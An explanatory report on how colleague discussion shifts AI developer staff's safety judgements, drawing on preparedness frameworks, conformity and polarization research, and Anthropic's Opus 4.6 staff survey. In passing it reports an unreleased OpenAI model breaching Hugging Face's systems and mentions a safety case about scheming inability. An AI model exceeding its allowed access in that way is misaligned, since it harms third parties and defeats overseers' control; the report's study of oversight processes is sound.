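# How Discussion with Colleagues Changes Safety Judgements among AI Developer Staff

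## What a change of safety judgement is and how it can be measured

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees have to judge how dangerous a model is before it is released, and sometimes before its training is finished. A safety judgement is a person's assessment of how dangerous an AI system or a decision about it is. This includes assessing whether the system has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's own rules call for additional safeguards.

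Test results inform these judgements but don't settle them, and employees often talk to colleagues before making up their minds. Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange views and reasons before reaching a judgement or decision. It can change what a person believes, what a person says, or both. An engineer who enters a launch review worried and leaves calling the model safe may have learned something from her colleagues, or she may have decided that her worry was not worth the trouble of defending. The minutes would look the same in either case, although the company may have corrected an error in the first and has lost a warning in the second.

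### Who judges, and where they talk

The staff are the engineers who build and deploy models, the researchers who train them, the evaluators who test them for dangerous abilities, and the policy staff who write and interpret the company's safety rules. Some of their discussion is formal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, staff run automated tests with scores fixed in advance as warning signs, then send a report of the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study. Its conclusion reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which leaves much room for discussion to influence it. The chair makes any final decisions for the group. OpenAI's leadership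 appoints the chair and the members, decides whether to release the model, and can act without the group. These were the arrangements in April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

That procedure requires three judgements. Staff judge whether the model has reached a certain level of ability, then whether the safeguards are good enough for that level, and leadership judges whether the company should accept the remaining risk. Two evaluators may agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether to release it. Researchers who ask them only "Is this model safe?" cannot tell which of these judgements a discussion changed, so they need to ask about each one separately.

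Other occasions are much quicker. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. In threshold surveys, which Anthropic has used, a company asks employees whether a model has reached a given level. Much of the discussion presumably takes place in ordinary team meetings and chat channels, where nobody records what each person thought beforehand.

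Teams can change over time, and a study that followed one team's judgements over several releases would have to account for reorganisations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Private and stated judgement

A private judgement is what a person believes, and the best available measure of it is an answer that colleagues and managers cannot see. A stated judgement is what the person says in front of them. Scholars of power have long drawn this distinction. The anthropologist James Scott called what people say in front of the powerful "public transcripts" and what they say out of earshot "hidden transcripts". *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) applied Scott's idea to how company teams discuss AI ethics, and found that what people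 were willing to say depended partly on who was in the room.

If we distinguish private judgements from those stated aloud, a discussion can have four results. In an invented example, a researcher asks an engineer for the chance, in per cent, that a new model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. She gives a private figure before and after the meeting, and the researcher also notes the figure she gives aloud at the start and at the end.

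| Result of the discussion | Private, before | Stated, at the start | Stated, at the end | Private, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both change | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the statement changes | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| The belief changes unspoken | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

Telling all four results apart requires both the figures people state in the meeting and the figures they give privately. An observer with only the stated figures could not distinguish "both change" from "only the statement changes", and would miss an unspoken change of belief. The private figures alone would not show that an engineer had given way in public while keeping her view.

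The invented engineer is also unusually frank in opening the meeting with her true figure. A real engineer might privately think 60 but start by saying 40 because she knows her manager wants to launch. The gap between her private and stated figures is then there from the start, so the discussion did not cause it, though the expectation of a discussion may have. This is the reason for recording the opening statement as well as the closing one.

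Developers already run channels for collecting staff reports and forecasts, which may well be useful but don't measure private judgements of a model's safety. In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised a process through which staff could anonymously notify the officer in charge of possible breaches. It describes the governance commitments in a later version as similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores developers' published safety rules, quotes a promise by xAI, the maker of the Grok models, to let employees report noncompliance anonymously, and another to survey them on coming developments such as capability gains and benchmark results. An evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous has no breach to report if the company has kept every rule, and forecasts of next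 year's benchmark scores don't show whether staff think the model about to be released is safe.

Even a confidential rating only approximates what a person believes. In a team of five, a manager may be able to guess who gave the one high number, and the staff know this, which may affect the ratings they give. Full anonymity is impossible because the researcher has to link each person's two ratings. The usual compromise is to give each person a code that only an outside party can match to a name.

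### The before-and-after design

The study that would answer the question has a simple outline. Staff read the same file on a model and rate it privately. Some of them, chosen by lot, then discuss it with colleagues, while the rest do something else for the same length of time. Everyone then rates the model privately again. The people who rate twice without discussing are the comparison group, and the estimate of what the discussion did is

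effect of discussion = (D2 − D1) − (C2 − C1),

where D1 and D2 are the average ratings of the staff who discussed, before and after, and C1 and C2 are those of the comparison group. Suppose the staff who discussed go from 60 to 45 and the comparison group from 60 to 52. The raw change among those who talked is 15 points downward, but 8 of those points turned up without any talk, so the discussion accounts for about 7.

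A rating might change without discussion for several reasons, one of which is new information. Participants in *RiskLens* (2026), a study of a tool that presents people with past AI incidents, revised their risk assessments after working through the cases, and one explained that the scores should change because the cases were real. The same thing happens in a launch review when a new test result arrives between the two ratings. If the result arrives during the meeting, the change is harder to interpret, because colleagues have passed on a fact that a memo could have conveyed just as well. A stricter study would give the comparison group that memo. It might also add a group that sees colleagues' ratings without hearing their reasons, to test whether the ratings alone change people's judgements.

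People's answers can also change after further thought. The interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) let participants adjust their answers afterwards. Asking an engineer for a number may itself make her think more about the question, and she may give a different number the next day even if she has spoken to nobody.

Opinions also drift slowly with events, which would have made this study hard to run at OpenAI in August 2026 without a comparison group. The company was dealing with a breach by one of its own unreleased models of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7 it determined that another model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, as Help Net Security reported. An employee who rated Astra in July and again at the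 end of August would probably have changed her rating even if she had attended no meetings.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared 89 people's survey answers before and after an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the probability of an existential AI catastrophe rose by 6 percentage points. Estimates went up for 29 people, went down for 6 and stayed the same for 54. An imbalance that large is unlikely to be noise, but the survey covered only one audience and cannot separate the effect of what people heard at the event from the effect of being asked twice. People answered in bands, and the average was calculated from the midpoint of each band, so anyone whose estimate moved only within a band counts among the 54.

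In *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, the social psychologists Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962) used the full design on a different question. They gave people twelve everyday dilemmas, each with a safe option and a riskier one that offered a greater reward if it succeeded, and asked for the lowest chance of success at which they would take the risk. Groups then discussed the dilemmas and decided jointly, after which the members decided again in private. The joint decisions were riskier than the members' earlier individual ones. The later private decisions were riskier by the same amount, and remained so two to six weeks later. People who had no discussion did not shift. In the terms of the table, both the statement and the belief had changed, and the comparison group makes the passage of time an unlikely explanation. However, the study measured participants' willingness to accept a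 risk whose size they could set themselves. An evaluator's estimate of how dangerous a model is might respond differently to discussion.

The design has weaknesses that would matter more inside a company than in a laboratory. Staff in the comparison group share a canteen and a chat server with the staff who held discussions. If they hear what was said, the two groups' ratings will become more alike and the measured effect will shrink. People may also feel bound to their first rating, which hides some of the change; a further group that rates only once, after its discussion, would help to show how much. The second rating has to come before the company announces its decision, or it will partly measure deference to the outcome. At OpenAI this takes some care, because employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Sample size is also a problem.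 People who talk to one another influence one another, so sixty employees in ten discussion groups provide closer to ten independent observations than sixty, and a company has only one top advisory group. The average can also stay the same when individual ratings change. If three engineers start at 20, 50 and 80 and all end at 50, the mean does not show that they now agree.

### Why outsiders have so little access

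A limited search of research papers and the wider web found no before-and-after study of staff at a frontier developer. One may exist, perhaps inside a company that doesn't plan to publish it. The gap is not very surprising, since researchers report difficulty getting access to these companies.

Widder and colleagues explain that many of the teams they approached were reluctant to let them in, because company discussions of AI ethics often involve proprietary information and very sensitive ethical or legal matters. They ended up with twelve employees in three teams at two companies, a technology multinational and a media streaming firm. They had the employees discuss hypothetical products in a card game, then interviewed them about their ordinary discussions at work. Their paper also points out that researchers have managed long studies of secretive places before, including NASA and a nuclear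 weapons laboratory. But a private developer can refuse access, while public bodies often answer to some form of outside scrutiny, and medicine has professional duties and legal accountability that AI companies lack.

Contracts add to the difficulty, because technology companies commonly bind staff to keep information confidential, and an employee who described a threshold review to an outside researcher could be in breach. The company also has reason to avoid creating a dated file showing that a third of the evaluators privately thought a model unsafe a week before its release. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask for such a file, and it would be awkward for the company even if the majority had been right. A commenter in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, mentioned the time that staff spend checking internal documents before release and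 the chance that a reader misinterprets them and makes an issue of it. This is weak evidence, since it is one person's remark about documents, but both problems would be worse in a study of live deliberation.

Outsiders do sometimes get access to a developer's safety work. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a team of six examined a safety case from Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, here because the model lacks the ability to pursue hidden aims. One round of review took four person-months. The reviewers saw substantial value in some form of open review, even where parts of the evidence have to stay confidential, and they recommended that developers write safety cases in a no-blame culture that treats challenge as healthy. However, they had access only to the finished argument, and access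 to the conversations in which staff arrived at it would be a separate request. A developer that wanted to study those conversations would probably do best to run the experiment itself and let an outside party hold the private ratings.

### Which evidence comes closest

Until somebody does so, we have to rely largely on evidence about other people, and we should be strict about how directly each kind applies. The most direct evidence concerns staff at frontier developers who judge their own employer's models, with their jobs and working relationships at stake. It is scarce and consists mostly of company documents, surveys such as Anthropic's, and accounts by former staff.

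Machine-learning researchers and software engineers in other settings are the next closest group to developer staff. They know the technology and many work in similar teams, but they usually assess a paper, a piece of code or a product feature, and their mistakes have less serious consequences. This group includes the teams that Widder and colleagues observed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* also covers this group, but its anonymised interviews record researchers' views only once, with no second measurement after discussion. AI-risk experts, such as forecasters and academics who study catastrophic harm, are less similar to developer staff. They debate similar questions but rarely face pressure from a manager to meet a launch date. Other groups, including the Harvard audience and the 1962 participants, are the least similar.

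The studies with stronger designs tend to be less similar to the setting of AI developer staff. Bem and colleagues collected private ratings before and after discussion and had a comparison group, but their participants were deciding about everyday dilemmas. Their experiment is good evidence that discussion can change what people privately decide. It provides little evidence of the size or even the direction of the effect in a launch review, where participants know one another, have a financial interest in the answer, and will continue working together.

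## How discussion moves individual judgements

Psychologists have studied for decades how people's judgements change when they learn what others think. Most participants were students, and few of the questions were about AI, but the results show how discussion could change a safety judgement. After a discussion, people's views may move closer to the group's average, the minority may adopt the majority's view, or the whole group may move further in the direction it already leaned.

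These processes can lead the same people to different decisions. Suppose five colleagues privately put the chance of serious harm from a release at 2, 2, 3, 5 and 20 percent. Their mean estimate is 6.4 percent and their median, the middle value, is 3 percent. Most of that difference comes from the colleague who said 20 percent, and what happens to her estimate depends on which of these processes occurs.

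### Averaging

In the simplest account, each person replaces her estimate with a weighted average of all the estimates, including her own, and does the same again in the next round. The statistician Morris DeGroot set out this model in 1974. In symbols,

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t),

where x_i(t) is person i's estimate after t rounds and w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1. If all five colleagues weigh everybody equally, at 0.2 each, they arrive at 6.4 percent after a single round. This is the most complete form of convergence, a narrowing of the spread of judgements within a group. The mean has not moved, but four people are now more worried than they were and the fifth is much less so.

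In practice, colleagues rarely give everyone's view equal weight. Suppose one of the two people at 2 percent is senior, and everyone, including her, gives her view a weight of 0.6 and each of the other four views a weight of 0.1. The team then settles at 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 5 + 20) = 4.2 percent. If the senior person is instead the one at 20 percent, the team settles at 13.2 percent. The second estimate is about three times the first, even though the team has the same information about the model in both cases.

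According to *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), a survey of such models, a team reaches agreement this way only if, after some number of rounds, at least one person's starting view carries weight with everybody. Two subteams that never listen to each other can disagree forever. *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks* (2023) explains that any agreement reached is a weighted average of the starting opinions. Averaging therefore cannot move anyone outside the range of starting estimates, which for the five colleagues is 2 to 20 percent.

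Most people don't give up their first view so readily. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen allowed for this in 1990 by letting each person stay partly attached to where she started:

x_i(t+1) = a × Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − a) × x_i(0).

*Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) writes the model in this form and calls the first coefficient a person's susceptibility. Someone with a = 1 behaves as in DeGroot's model, and someone with a = 0 never changes her estimate. With equal weights and a = 0.5, the five colleagues settle at 4.2, 4.2, 4.7, 5.7 and 13.2 percent. Each ends halfway between her own first estimate and the group's mean, so the worried colleague ends at 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 20 = 13.2. The range halves from 18 percentage points to 9, and the mean stays at 6.4 percent.

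People also differ in how stubborn they are. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the general solution for the final estimates as (I − AW)⁻¹(I − A)x(0), where W is the matrix of weights, A is the diagonal matrix of each person's susceptibility and I is the identity matrix. This holds if everyone is at least slightly stubborn and everyone's view can reach everyone else. Suppose the worried colleague refuses to move while the other four stay half attached to their first views. Those four end at about 5.3, 5.3, 5.8 and 6.8, and the team's mean rises to 8.7. One immovable person can shift a group's average towards her own view, whether she is worried or optimistic.

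Teams also meet more than once. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) includes a version of the model in which people start each discussion with the opinions they held at the end of the last. In this version, with equal weights and a = 0.5, the worried colleague moves from 20 to 13.2 after the first meeting, 9.8 after the second and 8.1 after the third. After a month of weekly meetings, little of her disagreement would remain, even though she concedes only half the remaining distance each time.

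The equation does not show whether she has changed her mind. In *Opinion Dynamics* (2025)'s interpretation, each person has a fixed, private innate opinion, and only the expressed opinion changes. She would then say 13.2 in the meeting while still believing 20. The same numbers would also fit a real but partial change of belief.

A classic experiment by Muzafer Sherif suggests that converging with a group can change people's private judgements. Sherif asked people to estimate how far a point of light moved, although the movement was an illusion. The encyclopedia article *Social Influence* reports that people who watched the light in groups gradually converged on a shared estimate and kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone. They had no measurement or right answer to check against, which probably made other people's estimates unusually persuasive. An evaluator reading a benchmark score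 has more to go on, but her position is closer to that of Sherif's participants when she has to answer a question such as "how likely is serious harm?"

### The pull of the majority

A release decision is usually yes or no, and groups do not always reach it by averaging their members' opinions. In *Group Decision and Social Interaction* (1973), the psychologist James Davis described the alternatives as social decision schemes, which are rules that state how probable each group decision is for every possible split of opinion. If four of five colleagues favour release and one favours holding it back, a majority scheme gives release with certainty, while a proportional scheme gives it with a probability of 0.8. Under a scheme called "truth wins", the objector prevails if she is right and can prove it, but a forecast of harm, unlike a mathematics problem, usually cannot be proved.

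The rule for combining judgements can decide the outcome. If the company held back any model it judged to have more than a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm, the five colleagues would vote four to one for release, but the model would be held back if the company used their average estimate of 6.4 percent.

Majority rule also exaggerates whatever lean exists among the staff from whom a group is drawn. Davis's method multiplies the probability of each split by the probability that the scheme then produces a given decision, and adds the results:

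P(release) = Σ_k π_k d_k,

where π_k is the chance that k members favour release and d_k is the chance that a group with that split chooses it. Suppose 80 percent of a large staff favour release and the company picks panels of five at random. Under majority rule, 94 percent of those panels will choose release. If 80 percent of staff favoured holding the model back, 94 percent of panels would hold it. The decisions are more lopsided than the staff, although no member has changed her mind.

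However, members do often change at least their answers. The best-known evidence comes from experiments reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), in which 123 male college students each sat with a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The rest of the group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but the students gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8 percent of those 12 trials. About a quarter of the students never did.

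Students gave the wrong answer 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, and larger majorities added little. By this measure, the worried colleague who faces four others is already under nearly as much pressure as a larger group would exert. Students who had a partner who answered correctly made a quarter as many errors, which is one reason some procedures appoint a dissenter.

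In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) explains that he told the majority not to dispute the student's answers or even look surprised at them. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of knowing what others have said. A launch review also exposes staff to their colleagues' reasons, tone and authority over promotions.

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's task. It found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that conformity tended to be higher in countries whose cultures place more weight on the group than on the individual. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports an average error rate of 25 percent across the 44 closest replications of Asch's experiment. Most participants in those replications, like Asch's, were male American students. Colleagues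 know each other, but results on how familiarity affects conformity are mixed. Bond and Smith cite one Japanese study that found much more conformity among friends than among strangers and another that found no such difference.

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. The error rate was 33 percent without payment and 25 percent when correct answers earned money. On political questions, such as whether the Swiss government should have more power, 38 percent of answers conformed to the group's. The effect therefore extends beyond students in the 1950s and questions about lines.

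Evidence conflicts on whether people conform less when a decision is serious. The fall from 33 to 25 percent suggests that they do. But in an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, 90 people identified suspects or described figures they had seen, alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. A reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, but it is plausible that people who badly want to be right and cannot work out the answer pay more attention to what others say. Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is a hard task, so its high stakes may increase conformity.

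Two-thirds of the answers in Asch's critical trials were still correct. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that psychologists have described the results selectively, emphasising conformity over independence. This is a fair correction to textbook accounts. Even so, a safety team would have reason for alarm if the only person who saw a problem had a one-in-three chance of agreeing that it wasn't there.

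### Why people go along

Asch interviewed his students afterwards and found that they had yielded for different reasons. Some quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Some students came to believe the majority but kept giving their own answer because they felt obliged to report what they saw.

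Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called these reasons informational and normative influence, terms psychologists still use. Under informational influence, people change their views because they take others' views or arguments as evidence. Under normative influence, they change what they say, and sometimes what they believe, to gain acceptance or avoid a penalty. The worried colleague who reasons that four competent people have probably seen something she missed is responding to informational influence. If she says 5 percent because she doesn't want to be the person who delays the launch, the influence is normative.

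In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate normative and informational influence with a version of Asch's task. Their 101 students at New York University judged two series of lines, during which the rest of the group gave 24 wrong answers. Students who answered aloud, face to face, made an average of 7.08 errors that matched the group's, while those who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons made 5.92. Normative pressure should be weaker when nobody can see who is answering, so the difference is a rough measure of it. The remaining errors may reflect informational influence, but many students had not realised that their answers were anonymous, so the experiment probably understates the effect of real anonymity.

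The largest effect came from giving people a common goal. Deutsch and Gerard told some of the students behind partitions that they belonged to a group, and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Although the reward was for accuracy, these students made 12.47 errors on average, more than twice as many as those who answered in the same anonymous way but weren't told they were a group. Seven of the fifteen mentioned a sense of obligation to the others. A developer that tells its launch team "we succeed or fail together" may well motivate people, but it could also make it harder for any one of them to disagree with the rest.

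Writing down an answer before seeing anyone else's had the opposite effect. Students who wrote on a sheet they kept averaged 1.67 errors face to face, and those who signed the sheet and handed it in averaged 2.52. Errors rose slightly when the experimenters removed the lines before anyone answered, from 3.00 to 4.08 in the face-to-face series where students had not written an answer first. This fits the experimenters' expectation that people are easier to influence when they are less sure.

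Franzen and Mader describe a study that, unlike the evidence above, involved discussion in the ordinary sense. In it, 58 people gave their opinion on a local political issue. After 30 to 45 minutes of face-to-face discussion, 38 percent of those who took part had changed their opinion, compared with 8 percent of a comparison group that read information contradicting their view. This resembles the stricter design in which the comparison group gets a memo, and it suggests that discussion adds something a memo does not. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few participants, and the figures cannot show whether the extra change came from better arguments or from social pressure.

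### Group polarization

Averaging individual judgements with equal weights does not change a group's mean, but in many experiments the mean shifts after discussion. A shift further in the direction the group already leaned is called group polarization.

Researchers first noticed the effect of discussion on judgement as a shift towards risk. James Stoner, in his master's thesis *A Comparison of Individual and Group Decisions Involving Risk* (1961), gave management students at MIT twelve dilemmas, each with a safe option and a riskier one. The students answered alone, then discussed the dilemmas in groups and agreed on joint answers. The joint answers were on average riskier than their individual answers, though many people at the time expected committees to be cautious. Wallach, Kogan and Bem confirmed this "risky shift" the following year with private ratings and a comparison group.

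Discussing some dilemmas made people more cautious, so the earlier finding of shifts towards risk does not imply that discussion makes safety teams reckless. Stoner's later paper, *Risky and Cautious Shifts in Group Decisions* (1968), connected the direction of the shift to widely held values. People who began on the cautious side tended to become more cautious after talking.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni then showed that discussion can also shift judgements that don't involve risk. For *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969), they had French secondary-school students rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans on a seven-point scale, first alone, then jointly in groups of four, then alone again. The students were at first mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans. Discussion moved both attitudes further from neutral, making the students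 more favourable to de Gaulle and more critical of Americans, and the change showed in the ratings they gave alone afterwards.

Psychologists have offered two main explanations. According to persuasive-arguments theory, people shift because they hear reasons they had not thought of, and in a group that leans one way, most of the new reasons support that side. Suppose each of the four unworried colleagues knows a different reason to think the model safe, and the fifth knows one reason to think it dangerous. Once they have shared these, each of the four has three new reasons to think the model safe and one to think it dangerous. A colleague who began at 2 percent could sensibly go down to 1, even though nobody had started that low. If all four had been relying on the same reason, they would have had nothing new to tell one another, and the theory would predict little or no shift.

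According to social-comparison theory, judgements shift because people want others to think well of them. People like to see themselves as having somewhat more than the average amount of whatever quality their group admires. In a team that prides itself on not being alarmist, a colleague who puts the risk at 5 percent may have thought she was calm until she heard two others say 2 percent. She lowers her estimate to keep her place. In a team that admires vigilance, she would have a reason to raise it. On this account, hearing other people's estimates is enough to cause the shift, even without hearing their arguments.

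In *Group Polarization* (1986), Daniel Isenberg combined 33 effects from 21 published articles to compare two explanations for polarization, social comparison and persuasive arguments. He found support for both and concluded that they work together, with persuasive arguments tending to produce the larger effects. They are hard to separate in practice, since learning that a colleague said 2 percent may prompt a person to think of reasons for that estimate. Still, the review is evidence against the view that polarization is mere conformity. A team can become more extreme through an honest exchange of reasons if the reasons its members bring mostly support one side.

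Applying this to safety estimates requires deciding what counts as neutral. The experiments used the middle of a rating scale, but a chance of harm has no such obvious midpoint. Five percent is far below even odds and may be far above what a company can accept. Suppose our five colleagues would hold a release at 10 percent. Four of their estimates are below that limit and so is the average, so the research predicts a further move towards safety. If the limit were 5 percent, most estimates would still be below it but the average would be above it, and the prediction would be unclear.

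Suppose instead that three of the five had said 20 percent, one 5 percent and one 2 percent. Their mean would be 13.4 percent, which is above the same 10 percent limit, so this team would start out worried.

| Process | Team that starts out thinking the model safe (2, 2, 3, 5, 20) | Team that starts out worried (20, 20, 20, 5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal weights | All end at 6.4 | All end at 13.4 |
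| Averaging, half attached to first view | 4.2, 4.2, 4.7, 5.7, 13.2 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7, 9.2, 7.7 |
| Pull to the majority | Release; the worried colleague moves down towards the other four | Hold; the two unworried colleagues move up towards 20 |
| Group polarization | Mean falls below 6.4, and some may end below 2 | Mean rises above 13.4, and some may end above 20 |

Whether discussion makes people more reckless or more alarmed depends on where the team began. Averaging softens most members' initial leanings, while the other two processes reinforce them. Hiring and team composition therefore matter a great deal, because a safety group of worried people and a product group of confident ones could read the same file, discuss it separately and end up further apart.

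The mean can fall without polarization. If the worried colleague joins the others at 3 percent, the mean drops from 6.4 to 3 though no one else has moved. A senior person at 2 percent can also lower it, as in the case where everyone settled at 4.2. The clearest sign of polarization is that a group's members end up outside their starting range, which neither averaging nor a move to the majority can produce.

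### When the majority is a good guide

Whether the worried colleague gets closer to the truth by moving from 20 percent to 3 depends on why the others gave low figures. If the four of them examined the model separately, with different tests, and all found little danger, she has a strong reason to reconsider, but if they all read the same summary of one test, their figures rest on a single piece of evidence.

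Independent errors can make a group's majority judgement more accurate than any one member's. Suppose each of five people has a 70 percent chance of judging correctly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority of them will be right 84 percent of the time. If they all rely on one test and are therefore right or wrong together, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time, the same as any single member. When individuals are more often wrong than right, the majority does worse than a single member. If each has a 40 percent chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 32 percent of the time.

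Averages behave similarly. If n people's errors have the same variance σ² and any two are correlated by ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ].

When five people's errors are independent, the typical error of their average is about 45 percent of one person's. When their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 77 percent, and consulting fifty such people instead of five lowers it only to 71 percent. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that everyone shares. For example, if the standard test fails to bring out a dangerous ability and the true chance of harm is 30 percent, the colleague who estimated 20 percent was the closest, and each point she moved toward the group's average took her further from the true figure.

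Developer staff may make the same errors for several reasons. They often work from the same test results, and they may have learned the same methods, read the same internal posts and hold shares in the same company. Discussion can add to the problem because when the second speaker adjusts her figure towards the first speaker's, a third person hears two opinions that are not fully independent. Asch argued at the end of his article that consensus is productive only if each person contributes independently from her own experience and insight. The risk is greatest when one member knows a fact that the others lack, which psychologists call a hidden profile, because if the group votes before she shares it, the others can't take it into account.

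The number of people who hold a view is informative only after someone has asked how each of them reached it. The lone dissenter may still be wrong, perhaps because she misread the file, and a team that always deferred to its most worried member would release very little.

### Groups that deliberated about AI, or with it

A few researchers have recorded similar changes in groups whose task involved AI. The participants were lay people and teachers, not developer staff, and none was judging a frontier model. Their discussions still resemble a launch review more than experiments in which people judge lines on cards, because the participants could give reasons.

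Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, asked eight groups in Austria whether the public employment agency should deploy an algorithm that scores job-seekers' chances of finding work. The 31 participants had no technical background in AI. They voted anonymously, read printed explanations of the system, discussed it and made a joint decision, then voted anonymously again. Eleven of them changed their vote, compared with two of the twelve other people who read the explanations alone. The comparison is only suggestive because the numbers are small and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two settings.

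One group of four retired volunteers began with three votes against deployment and one in favour, and ended with a joint yes. One member said that she now agreed, "not because I've changed my mind, but because I want an overall solution". Another said yes while admitting that he leaned towards no. This looks like a plain case of normative influence, except that both also voted yes on the anonymous slip afterwards. They may have felt bound by what they had just said, or have found reasons for it in the minutes between. An anonymous vote taken right after a discussion may therefore still reflect some of the pressure to agree. Schmude and colleagues hesitated to call the episode groupthink, the pursuit of agreement at the expense of scrutiny, because the members expressed their doubts openly and did not think they all agreed.

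Another group of four moved the other way, from three votes for deployment to none. One member had been in favour until he read how the algorithm weighted men and women differently, and he explained this to the rest. A colleague who had been leaning towards yes called these strong arguments. The influence was mostly informational, and members changed both what they said and how they voted anonymously. In a third group, of five job-seekers, the joint decision was no although three members still voted yes on their slips, so the decision did not reflect what most of the group believed.

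These were the only three groups that started out split with a majority on one side, and all three decided against that majority. But the members had read the explanations after their first vote, so some may have changed their minds before the discussion began. With only three cases, the result is mainly a reason not to assume that the larger side always wins.

The influence of a majority was clearer in an experiment with 20 English teachers in China. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) put the teachers in pairs, added an AI with an equal vote to each pair, and asked each group to rank three student essays. A trained model supplied the AI's scores and explanations, while a researcher secretly controlled when it spoke. In seven of the ten groups, one teacher found that the other teacher and the AI had both ranked the essays differently from her. Five of these seven teachers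 adopted the majority's ranking in their final, separately recorded votes, and the other two moved closer to it.

Many of the teachers who changed their rankings credited their colleague's arguments, but they rarely credited the AI's. One, however, said she still disagreed after hearing her colleague and began to doubt herself only when she saw that the AI's ranking matched her colleague's. She treated the match as independent confirmation, which it may have been, since the AI had scored the essays without hearing the discussion. The study had no groups without the AI, so it cannot show how many teachers would have changed their rankings after talking only to their colleague.

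The teachers described a different kind of pressure in their ordinary work. One told Zheng and colleagues that she had changed her stated judgements of essays to match those of senior teachers even when she privately disagreed, and shared some of her own views only later, when she explained the results to her students.

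## Anthropic's staff survey and the answers revised after follow-up

The closest documented case of developer staff revising a safety judgement after contact with colleagues comes from Anthropic. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Five first gave answers suggesting that the model could already do this work or would soon be able to. Anthropic contacted all five, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met that threshold.

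The follow-up was one-to-one, so it provides little evidence about how a team's judgements converge or polarize in group discussion. Staff were also judging what the model could do, which Anthropic used as a proxy for risk, rather than how much harm it might cause. The case still matters because the model was their own employer's and a decision depended on their answers.

### What Anthropic asked its staff

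In the system card released with Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic defined the threshold as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. A model with this ability might speed up AI progress so much that the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk stopped working. For such a model, Anthropic's rules required the company to meet a set security standard and to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

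Automated tests could no longer rule the ability out, because Opus 4.6 did too well on them. It scored 0.6124 on one set of research tasks, where only a score below 0.6 would have counted as evidence that it lacked the ability. In another test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster with an experimental set-up. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The company therefore wrote that its conclusion rested "primarily" on the staff survey. Its other evidence included records of the model failing real tasks that a new researcher would have found straightforward.

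Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic) within three months. Respondents were to assume improvements in tooling and in scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks. A yes meant the respondent put the chance above 50 percent.

Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on heavy users of its models. This time it included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It reasoned that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, which would make a model look more capable than it is across the company. But it acknowledged that people who have hardly used a model cannot judge it well.

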